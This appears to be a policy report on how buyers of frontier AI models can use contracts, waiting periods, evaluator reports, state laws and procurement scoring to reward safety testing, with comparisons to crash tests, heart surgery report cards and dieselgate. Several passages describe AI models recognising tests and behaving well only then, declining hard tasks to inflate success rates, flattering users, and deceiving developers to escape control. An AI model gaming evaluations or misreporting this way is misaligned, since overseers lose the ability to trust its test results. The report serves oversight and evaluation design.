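The basic contract term is version pinning, in which the supplier agrees to keep a model's weights unchanged for a stated period and not to send requests to another model. Microsoft already comes close to this. It fixes a model's weights once the model is on general sale, and customers on standard plans can refuse automatic upgrades until the retirement date. A stricter contract would also cover the model's safety filters and default settings, since changing these can change its answers too.

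Pinning gives developers a reason to release less often. A developer that has to keep each version available for 18 months will be serving six or seven versions at any time if it releases every 12 weeks, and about 20 if it releases every four weeks. Each version takes up computers that could run a newer model. Anthropic listed 16 active models in early December 2026, although some are the same model with different safeguards. In the release formula from Zhang and colleagues, making releases more expensive lengthens the interval between them.

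Staying on one model version for a long time can make the eventual change harder. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2027 and recommends moving to Opus 5.5, the fifth Opus version after it. A customer who stayed on 4.5 has avoided four migrations but has to deal with all the changes at once.

Notice periods should reflect how long the customer needs to test a replacement. Sixty days is too short for a company that takes three months to choose and approve a model. The period should start only when the replacement is available in the form the customer will use. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft upgraded some GPT-4o customers to GPT-5.1, which it had not previously offered on their type of plan. These customers could have tested it on another plan, but its speed there might have differed.

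Buyers could also ask for a regression report, a list of what the new version does worse than the old one. The supplier would run both versions on the same tests with the same settings, and report changes in cost and speed as well as accuracy. OpenAI's disclosure about omitted obstacles and Google's warning about Carbon's extra reasoning each provide part of this information. A full report should include margins of error, because with 100 tests a few will show a decline by chance. The supplier chooses the tests, which is the main weakness of such a report.

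Buyers can make up for that by running their own repeated trials. A company could keep 50 tasks from its own work, run each one eight times on the old and new versions, and count the tasks each version completes every time. At the average cost per task in Artificial Analysis' index, the 400 runs needed for each version would cost $1,600 with GPT-6.2 Astra and about $10,600 with Claude Fable 5.2. The company should keep the tasks unpublished so that developers can't tune models to them. Since the supplier still receives every task the company runs, the contract should forbid training on them, and the company should replace some of them each time.

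Such trials could change what developers work on if enough buyers used them. In the example based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a developer rewarded at 1.5 for benchmark scores and 1 for reliability put only 0.33 units of effort into reliability. If buyers measured reliability and raised its reward to 1.5, the developer would triple its effort on reliability to 1 and reduce its effort on benchmark scores from 1.33 to 1. One company's private test would barely affect these rewards, but it would protect that company from a bad upgrade.

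### The price of a 60-day wait

A buyer can also make it a rule to wait a set time after a version's release before adopting it. Users may find faults in the meantime that the developer missed, as they did within days with GPT-4o's flattery. The buyer can run its own trials while it waits, so a two-month wait would not delay a company that already needs two months to test a model.

For other buyers, the cost depends on how fast models improve. In programming, the capability of the models in use grows by 1.04 standard deviations a year, so a 60-day wait gives up

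1.04 × 60 / 365 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations

on average. In terms of money, the price of a fixed level of capability falls by about 18% in 60 days. These are alternative measures of much the same loss, so a buyer shouldn't add them together.

In the applications that Zhang and colleagues tracked on OpenRouter, a new frontier version typically reached its largest share after about four weeks. A programming company that waited 60 days would often adopt a model as others were leaving it. If new versions came out every 12 weeks, the company would have the latest one for only 24 of every 84 days.

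A company that delays adopting new models can give up less by setting different waits for different jobs. It might wait 60 days or more for translation, where customers gain little from the newest model, but only two weeks for programming. Security fixes should be exempt from the wait. Waiting works partly because other customers use new models sooner. If nobody used a model in its first 60 days, only testers would be looking for its faults.

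A fixed waiting period protects the buyer but does little to slow the race between developers. If every buyer waited 60 days, each model would reach its customers 60 days after release, in the same order as before. A developer that spent four more weeks on testing would still reach customers four weeks later and lose about as much business to its rivals as it does now. To reward extra testing, buyers would have to shorten the wait for models whose developers can show that they tested them well.

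## Making documented testing a condition of purchase

A buyer can't watch a developer test a model, so any rule that rewards good testing has to rely on documents. Buyers can already ask for system cards, safety frameworks and outside evaluators' reports. Developers have to report serious incidents to the state of California, and independent audits will begin in Illinois in 2028.

| Document | Who writes it | What it is evidence of | Main gap |
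|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Which tests the developer ran, and the results it chose to publish | Nobody else has checked it |
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer's own rules for testing and release | The developer may not follow them |
| Evaluator's report | An outside body, often subject to the developer's review | What a second team found in the time it had | It covers only the risks the team studied |
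| Incident report | The developer, for a government office | A serious failure | Customers can't see it |
| Audit report | An independent auditor | Whether the developer followed its framework | The framework itself may be weak |

### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card is most useful if it describes the version on sale. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI developers, includes a survey that asked companies whether they had released the same version they tested. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai answered yes. Google said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model card did not mention them. Such changes may well be harmless, but buyers can't judge that if they don't know about the changes.

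Developers can also skip slow tests when they release a new version. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts tried to work out how to reconstruct a virus. It did not repeat them for Opus 4.7, and none of the nine companies ran one for its flagship model in the index. A buyer should therefore ask which results come from the version it is buying.

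A card can also give only half of the relevant results. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should test models for dangerous abilities both with and without safeguards. In their experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and o1 with fewer than 15%. A buyer who saw only the first result would have thought the two models equally risky. These models are old, and the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, but buyers can ask for results with and without safeguards for any model.

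Five of the nine companies had published a safety framework, which sets out what a developer intends to do. The Future of Life Institute found that these frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds, and without them an outsider can hardly tell whether a developer has broken its own rule. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. A contract could therefore name the framework in force at signing and require the developer to tell the customer about any change.

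### Outside evaluators' reports

An outside evaluator's report is stronger evidence than a system card because its writers have less to gain from a good result. How much stronger it is depends on the terms they worked under. The survey and system cards behind the index give some of those terms for four developers.

| | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
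|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest continuous access | 2 to 3 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Deepest access | A version without refusal training or filters | Safety filters off | Unreleased versions, some with visible reasoning | A version without refusal training or filters |
| Payment | Offered to all; some decline | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Publication | OpenAI approves findings from before release | Google publishes its own summary | Allowed after Anthropic's review | Not stated |
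| Finished before wide use inside the company | No | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

Being paid by a developer gives evaluators another reason to stay on good terms with it. Their reports still have value, and OpenAI and Google both said that payment never depends on the result. OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it, so their findings deserve more weight as far as payment is concerned.

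The developer's control over publication is a more serious problem for buyers. OpenAI ultimately decides which evaluators' findings appear in its system cards. An evaluator may publish separately, but needs approval to describe what it found before release. METR published a report under this arrangement and stated that OpenAI's redactions had not changed its conclusions. A buyer could ask every evaluator named in a card for a similar statement.

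None of the nine companies disclosed an independent review of its own safety tests. Such a review would check whether the developer ran its tests properly and interpreted them fairly, rather than run new ones. There may also be too few qualified evaluators. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity.

Even a long and independent evaluation can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real jobs, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators would see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of runs. After 300 runs, they would have a 30% chance of having seen no misbehaviour, compared with 0.2% if the model never recognised a test.

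Evaluators can make it harder for a model to recognise a test, and they can try to measure whether it does. OpenAI took records of its staff's work with coding agents and had GPT-5.5 redo parts of the same jobs, which resemble real work much more than invented exercises do. Apollo Research checked whether Meta's Muse Spark could tell that it was being evaluated. A buyer can ask how often evaluators saw signs that the model recognised a test. A low figure is only partly reassuring, since a model could recognise a test without revealing it.

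### What the law requires developers to publish

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which all three define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models in every state.

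| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Safety report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

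SB 53 (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) requires large developers to publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. If a large developer offers a new frontier model in California without such a document, a buyer has good reason to ask why.

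The law requires developers to publish a report but doesn't ensure that their testing was good. SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill. A developer can comply whether it tested for two days or two months. The reports also cover only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A hospital would not learn from such a report how often a model invents details in patients' notes.

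One other provision lets developers publish the report on the day of release, so a customer that upgrades immediately has no time to read it first. A second lets them decide, in their own frameworks, when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so a developer that makes frequent small improvements could release several versions without reporting on each. A buyer can close this gap by requiring, for every version it uses, either a new report or a signed statement that nothing relevant has changed.

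California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so they are of little direct use to customers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). From January 2027, California will publish an annual summary that does not name companies. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It covers only cases in which someone dies or is injured, a catastrophic risk comes true, or the model deceives its developer to escape control and clearly increases the danger. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify. A buyer who wants to hear about such events needs a contract that requires the developer to report them to customers.

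Contracts also matter because New York's RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* points out, and neither does the Illinois law. California forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. Buyers can protect themselves by copying the developer's main claims about testing into the contract as warranties, with a refund if they turn out to be false.

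A lost contract could also cost a developer far more than a fine. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. If a government department that spends $500 million a year with one developer stopped buying, the developer would lose 500 times that amount each year, although the public finding of wrongdoing behind a fine would also damage the developer's reputation.

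Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to more outside testing than the state laws require. Signing helps them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, and to give those evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. They also promise not to store or analyse evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to tune a model to the tests. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is demonstrably as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Because so few evaluators are available, the second exception could become common.

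OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company meets both California's law and the EU code. A customer anywhere can ask a developer to apply the same terms to the model it is buying, preferably with a number of days in place of "adequate time".

### Audits from 2028

SB 315 is the first state law to require someone other than the developer to check these documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a large developer must hire an auditor each year with proven competence in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with its framework duties, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. According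 to the Future of Life Institute, the auditor has access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act.

An audit like this could settle questions that a customer can't, such as whether the developer ran the tests reported in its system card. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that without outside verification, California could enforce its law only in fairly obvious cases. The group campaigns for stricter AI rules, but the argument is sound, because officials who see only a developer's account will rarely discover what it left out.

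However, the auditor checks the developer against the developer's own framework. If the framework calls for two days of automated tests and the developer runs them, it passes. A developer with a demanding framework is more likely to fail than one with vague promises, so buyers who treat a clean audit as proof of good testing could encourage developers to promise less. Buyers need to read the framework along with the audit.

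Annual audits are also infrequent compared with releases. A developer that releases a new version every 12 weeks would release four or five between audits. The audit would still show whether the company generally follows its rules, but the customer would need a separate report on the version it is buying.

Finding auditors may be difficult too. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 also required annual audits, but only from 2030, two years later than Illinois. The state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow. California dropped the audits from the final law, and New York also removed them from its act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

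### Grades from the July 2026 index

Few buyers have staff who can judge hundreds of pages on biological weapons or deceptive behaviour. The Future of Life Institute does some of this work for them and hopes that making safety practices easy to compare will pressure developers to improve.

For the July 2026 edition, the Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six categories. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the categories they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The Institute averaged their grades for each category, then averaged the six category grades.

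| Company | Overall | Score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
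| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

For a buyer interested in testing, the risk assessment grade is more useful than the overall grade because it covers internal and external tests. The top three companies have the same grade in this category, though the Institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead. Anthropic's overall lead comes from other categories, including governance and information sharing.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the grades describe companies, not products. They also go out of date quickly. The experts considered models including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by December all three developers had released newer flagships. The Institute could not check what companies reported, so a poor grade may reflect poor testing or just poor disclosure.

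Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts on the panel share the Institute's strong concerns about advanced AI. This may have made the grades harsher overall, but it is less likely to explain the large gaps between companies. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but those customers still need to know what the model can do without added controls. The Institute found no public mention that outsiders had tested the safety of Mistral's model before release.

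### What public buyers ask for

US federal agencies already have instructions to collect some of these documents. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for the government, issued three relevant memoranda in 2025. M-25-21 requires agencies to test AI before using it for high-impact purposes, such as decisions about people's benefits or safety. M-25-22, on purchasing, encourages agencies to try out proposed systems before choosing one. M-26-04, issued in December, tells agencies that buy language models to request a model card, system card or data card, and the supplier's acceptable use policy. Its purpose is to keep political bias out of the models' answers, so an agency could comply without looking at the results on dangerous capabilities.

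IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard for governments that buy AI, covers the process from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. It includes a method for evaluating suppliers and their products, but officials still have to decide how much a developer's safety testing should count.

These instructions are mainly about whether a system suits the agency's task. None of them awards points for the time a developer spent on testing or requires outside testing of a frontier model as a condition of purchase. No large buyer appears to have adopted either criterion, but the Department of War has set a 30-day target for adopting new models.

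The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes requiring suppliers to enter their models in benchmark tests before that department awards a contract. The department's own specialists, who know about classified threats and military conditions that a supplier can't reproduce, would also try to make the models fail. Workshops would teach purchasing officials how to use the results.

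The proposal would make the department less dependent on suppliers' documents. However, it would reward a developer's own testing only indirectly, if models with little testing did worse in the department's trials. It would also add just $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research, even though the department has cut its independent testing office.

As the state laws take effect, private companies may start asking for the same documents. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, Peltz and Lawrence (2025) predicted in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* that most businesses in the state would notice it through the checks companies make on their suppliers.

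### Weights and gates

Collecting test documents changes little unless the documents affect who wins the contract. In a typical tender, the buyer scores each bid on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. In a hypothetical tender, bid A offers a more capable model, and bid B offers a more reliable and better-tested one.

| | Capability | Reliability | Testing | Total with weights of 70/20/10 | Total with weights of 40/30/30 | With a gate of 50 on testing |
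|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid A | 100 | 70 | 20 | 86 | 67 | Excluded |
| Bid B | 70 | 90 | 80 | 75 | 79 | Accepted |

With the first set of weights, A's total is 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 86. One point of capability makes up for seven points of testing, so A wins easily although it has hardly tested its model. With the second set, one point of capability makes up for only about 1.3 points of testing, and B wins. If the buyer kept reliability at 20% and moved weight from capability to testing, B would win once the weight on testing exceeded about 22%.

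Even the second set of weights lets a developer make up for poor testing with a better model. Many buyers score capability relative to the best bid, so a much better version of A could lower B's capability score from 70 to 40. The two bids would then tie at 67, and any further improvement in A's capability would let it win even though its testing score is still 20.

A gate prevents this. If the buyer requires a testing score of at least 50, it rejects A before adding up any scores, however capable A's model becomes. A's developer can qualify only by testing more. But a gate doesn't reward testing beyond the minimum, so the buyer should also give testing some weight when comparing the bids that pass.

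In the example, requiring documented testing means the buyer gives up 30 points of capability, which could lead to more mistakes in a difficult job. A research laboratory might decide that this is too much to give up, while a company that wants to summarise invoices might not notice the difference.

That company could instead require a minimum capability score. Suppose it sets the minimum at 60, which is enough for the job, and gives reliability and testing equal weight. B then wins by 85 to 45. A few extra leaderboard points would not help a developer with this buyer, so the rule would weaken the reward for rank as well as strengthen the reward for testing.

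### Choosing a gate that works

A testing score out of 100 depends on the person who gives it. If scorers' errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, a developer that deserves 55 has a 16% chance of falling below a gate of 50. One that deserves 45 has the same chance of passing. Questions with factual answers are easier to apply and harder for a losing bidder to dispute. A buyer could, for example, require that:

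- the developer confirms in writing that it tested the version it is selling;
- at least one outside evaluator had continuous access for two weeks;
- the system card gives results both with and without safeguards; and
- the evaluator confirms that redactions did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI and Google would have met the second condition with the models they described in the survey. Anthropic and Meta gave no figure, so they would have had to supply one. If the buyer had required four weeks, neither OpenAI nor Google would have met it.

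If a buyer sets a testing requirement that no supplier meets, it will probably waive the requirement. Under the July grades, requiring at least a C for risk assessment would have left buyers with three companies to choose from, and requiring a B− would have left none. A buyer could start with a standard that two or three suppliers already meet, which would also keep some competition on price, and announce a higher standard a year before it takes effect.

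Buyers that wait before adopting new models could use the same conditions to decide which ones to adopt sooner. Suppose a buyer normally adopts a model 60 days after release, but only 30 days after release if the developer has met the testing conditions. If a developer delayed release by 28 days to do the testing, this buyer would adopt its model 58 days after the original release date, two days sooner than if the developer had skipped the tests. The buyer would never have to go without a model. The developer would still lose sales to buyers without such a rule.

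Developers could respond to any of these rules by improving their paperwork instead of their testing, since writing a longer system card costs much less than testing for another month. Buyers would then have created another measured task that draws effort away from testing. They can reduce this problem by asking for facts, such as the number of runs and the dates of each test, and checking some of them. If a developer has misreported 10% of its results, an assessor who repeats 20 of the tests at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one wrong result. Evaluators with security clearance would have to check the weapons-related tests, because developers can't safely give those to every customer.

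Testing conditions also cost small developers a larger share of their revenue. If each outside evaluation cost $500,000, a developer that released six versions a year would pay $3 million a year to have them all evaluated. That is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue, but 6% of the revenue of a developer that earns $50 million. The state laws apply most of their duties only to developers that earn over $500 million, while a buyer's testing condition would apply to every bidder unless the buyer made an exception.

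Exempting a company only because it is small would be hard to defend if its model were as dangerous as a larger company's. It makes more sense to match the conditions to the job and to what the model can do, so that a weak translation model needs little more than a reliability test. Buyers could also split the cost of an evaluation and all accept the same report. This is easiest with open-weight models, which buyers can have tested without the developer's permission. Sharing would also help buyers who lack the expertise to judge the documents themselves. But if most buyers relied on the same assessor, developers would learn what it looks for, and any danger it missed would affect all its clients.

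## What happened when large buyers rewarded safety or quality in other markets

No large buyer appears to have required outside testing of a frontier model before buying it, so nobody has measured the effect of such a rule. But governments, insurers and employers have rewarded safety or quality in other markets, and researchers have measured how suppliers responded. Builders and carmakers mostly did what the buyers hoped, but many heart surgeons and makers of diesel cars improved their results without improving what those results were supposed to measure.

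### Green buildings in California

Forty California cities had adopted green building rules by 2008. Most rules applied only to the cities' own buildings, and they usually required certification under LEED, a points system run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) tested whether private developers followed the cities' example.

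Cities that adopt such rules tend to be larger, richer and greener than others, so Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 of them with 180 cities that had a similar population and a similar share of Toyota Priuses, which they used as a sign of environmental tastes. Private developers in the adopting cities registered about 2.1 more buildings a year for LEED, an increase of roughly 30%. City governments registered only 0.56 more, so each extra public building came with nearly four extra private ones. In neighbouring cities without a rule, private registrations were 12% higher than in similar cities elsewhere.

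The result for the adopting cities is not conclusive. When Simcoe and Toffel compared each city before and after its rule, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. It remained significant for the neighbouring cities, which were a larger group.

The most likely explanation is that the rules broke a deadlock. Developers hesitated to plan green buildings because few local architects and contractors knew the standard, and those professionals had little reason to study for the LEED exam when nobody was asking for it. A city's rule guaranteed them some work. The number of accredited professionals rose by about 22% in adopting cities and 10% in neighbouring ones. The rules' effect was no larger in greener cities, although it should have been if they had worked by making developers aware of LEED. Simcoe and Toffel also cite an earlier study by Kenneth Corts, which found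 that government purchases of cars that can run on ethanol led more filling stations to sell it.

Private developers also had a financial reason to comply. Certified buildings earn 3% to 5% more rent, while the extra design and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project. Simcoe and Toffel did not measure whether the buildings were better for the environment. LEED gives points for design features, including cheap ones such as bike racks, and the evidence that certified buildings cost less to run is mixed.

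### Crash tests and car design

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began rating cars in 1995 with crash tests that go beyond the legal requirements. In 2012 it added a test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Within about two years, thirteen carmakers had redesigned models to do better in this test, according to *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014).

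Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that design changes made in response to the tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. For each test and year, they used

lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

F is the number of deaths in that kind of crash, and E is how much lower the death rate is in cars rated "good". G is the share of rated cars with a good rating, and G₀ was that share when the test began. If 1,000 people died, the death rate was 50% lower in cars rated "good", and their share had risen from 10% to 80%, the formula would give 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.6, or about 583 lives saved.

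The formula treats the entire rise in good ratings as an effect of the tests, although carmakers would probably have made some of the changes anyway. Schumacher and colleagues work for IIHS and did not adjust for drivers' ages or the weight of the cars. They calculate that a good rating in the 2012 test reduces the risk of death by 20% to 25%, while an earlier IIHS study that adjusted for such differences estimated a 12% reduction. The true total is therefore probably lower than 48,352, but even half of it would be a large benefit from a programme that cost insurers $600 million.

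Carmakers responded most to the specific things IIHS measured. The 2012 test covered only the driver's side. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers later ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one performed as well. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated "poor" because its body was pushed in up to 13 inches further than on the driver's side. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first, since every car has a driver. It started testing the passenger's side in 2017.

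These results concern public ratings, which any buyer could use or ignore. In Australia, some large buyers require a particular rating. The federal government buys only cars with five stars from ANCAP, the body that crash-tests new cars there, and in 2024 it cut the maximum age of the rating from six years to three (ANCAP, 2024). Governments at all levels buy 34,500 vehicles a year, about 3% of a market of roughly a million. But companies and other organisations with fleets buy more than half of new passenger cars, and about 60% of the fleet managers in a survey reported by NRMA (2023), a motoring organisation, also required five stars. If those managers buy as many cars on average as the others, their rules cover around 30% of new passenger cars.

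Falls reports in *ANCAP CEO says fleet buyers play crucial role in vehicle safety* that ANCAP's chief executive credited fleet buyers with getting carmakers to fit more safety features as standard. The claim is plausible, but ANCAP benefits when buyers rely on its ratings, and it gives no measurement of the fleets' effect. ANCAP's *Australians choosing to purchase safer vehicles* (2011) shows that cars with four or five stars already made up 71% of sales in 2010, the year before the federal government strengthened its purchasing guidelines.

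### Report cards on heart surgery

In December 1990, New York began publishing deaths after heart bypass surgery at each hospital, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and in November of that year Pennsylvania began publishing figures for both hospitals and surgeons. Many insurers and groups of large employers use such figures to choose hospitals for their networks.

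A surgeon can lower the death rate by operating better or by turning away patients who are likely to die. The states' adjustment for illness could not fully prevent surgeons from turning patients away, because a surgeon who has examined a patient knows more than the records show. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided this problem by studying elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals have little chance to choose these patients. The study compared changes in treatment and health in the two states with those in the rest of the country between 1987 and 1994.

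Bypass surgery became more common in New York and Pennsylvania, but only among healthier patients. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open blocked arteries, and their rate of readmission to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Hospital spending per patient rose by 3% to 4%, although that increase was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the two states only with their neighbours.

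The report cards had looked like a success to earlier researchers, who studied only patients who had surgery. When Dranove and colleagues limited their own data to these patients, they also found that deaths within a year fell, by about one percentage point. Much of that apparent improvement came from operating on healthier people.

One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. The data cover at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues note that the long-run effects could be better, since hospitals need time to improve and surgeons who perform poorly may eventually leave.

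### Diesel cars and the laboratory test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in 11 million diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The controls on nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, worked fully in the laboratory and switched off on the road. The European Court of Auditors explains in *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) that the test was easy to detect because every car followed the same 20-minute pattern of speeds on rollers. When several governments retested diesel cars on the road, almost all recent models exceeded the legal limit, some more than tenfold.

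European carmakers also had considerable influence over their testers. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment (2016), carmakers could choose among 28 national approval authorities, and the tests often took place in the carmakers' own laboratories, watched by inspectors the carmakers paid.

The same laboratory test also measured fuel use, where the effect of raising the stakes is especially clear. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compared official ratings with the fuel that more than 250,000 Dutch drivers bought over twelve years. For cars built before 2007, the gap was small and fairly stable. The EU then announced limits based on the ratings, and several countries tied car taxes to them. By 2014, new models used over 50% more fuel on the road than in the test. About 65% of the improvement in ratings since the policies began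 did not occur on the road.

Carmakers could do much of this without secret software, by removing wing mirrors, taping over the seams of the body and overinflating the tyres before a test.

Reynaert and Sallee also found that car buyers probably gained from the gaming overall, even if it fooled them. In the researchers' simulations, meeting the limits honestly would have hurt buyers more than the misleading ratings did, by raising prices or pushing them towards cars they liked less. Much of the harm from the gaming fell on the environment instead. Buyers of AI could have a similar interest in overlooking weak tests for dangerous abilities, because they get a cheaper or newer model while the victims of any cyberattack may be strangers.

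The EU has since added a test on public roads, with measuring equipment attached to the car. Earlier diesel models built to the latest standard emitted about 450 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car from 28 brands had passed the new test, which then allowed 168 milligrams per kilometre. Carmakers could still tune their cars to the test, since it leaves out aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C.

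### How frontier models compare

The four cases show that some conditions were not enough by themselves, but the markets differed in too many ways to tell exactly how much each condition mattered.

| | Who rewarded good results | How a supplier could look better than it was | Who ran or paid for the test | How long the tested product stayed on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green buildings | City governments, then private tenants | Collect cheap points | Nonprofit body; developers paid fees | Not applicable: each building was certified |
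| Crash tests | Car buyers, including fleets | Strengthen only the tested side | Insurers | Usually years |
| Heart surgery | Patients, insurers and employers | Avoid the sickest patients | State agencies | Not applicable: results covered past patients |
| Diesel cars | Regulators and tax authorities | Prepare for or recognise the test | Carmakers | Usually years |
| Frontier models | Mainly buyers who look at capability | Tune to the test, or have a model that recognises it | Mostly developers | Often two to three months before a successor |

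Large buyers can get suppliers to respond, but not necessarily in the way they want. Every new car in Europe had to pass the emissions test, and carmakers still gamed it. The fuel ratings became much less accurate once money depended on them. A safety test that works well while few AI buyers look at it could therefore stop working if buyers with a fifth of all spending required models to pass it.

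Governments probably have less direct influence over AI developers than over builders. Federal, state and local government accounts for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, according to a figure cited by Simcoe and Toffel. Anthropic, by contrast, kept growing quickly during its dispute with the US government. The Australian example is more encouraging, because private fleets, which together buy far more cars than the government, adopted much the same rule.

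Private buyers are most likely to copy a rule that also benefits them, as LEED benefited landlords. A company gains directly from a model that makes fewer mistakes in its accounts, but gains little from testing whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Reliability requirements should therefore spread more easily than requirements to test for catastrophic risks, which will probably need government or legal backing.

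Tests of frontier AI models resemble diesel emissions tests more than crash tests in how easily suppliers can game them. A car needs a strong enough body to protect a dummy in a 40-mile-per-hour crash, at least on the side that hits the barrier. But an AI model can recognise a test and behave well only then. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make diesel cars do this, while a model might learn it during training without anyone intending it.

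The EU's remedy applies fairly well to AI models. Evaluators can test them on copies of real work, as OpenAI has done, and keep checking them after release. Evaluators can also add tests when developers have adapted to the old ones, as IIHS does with carmakers, but they have to do it much faster. IIHS used its first crash test for 27 years before updating it, while OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure programming ability after 18 months.

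The heart surgery case also suggests that buyers should count declined tasks separately, and that evaluators rather than developers should choose which tasks a model has to attempt. Suppose an AI model succeeds at 95% of 80 easy tasks and half of 20 hard ones, and so completes 86 out of 100. If it declined all the hard tasks, its success rate on the tasks it attempted would rise from 86% to 95%, but it would complete only 76.

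Independent testers are valuable but don't prevent gaming. State agencies ran the heart surgery report cards, yet surgeons could still improve their figures by choosing their patients. Insurer-funded testing by IIHS worked better, partly because insurers pay less in claims when cars protect people, so they have a reason to want tests that predict real injuries.

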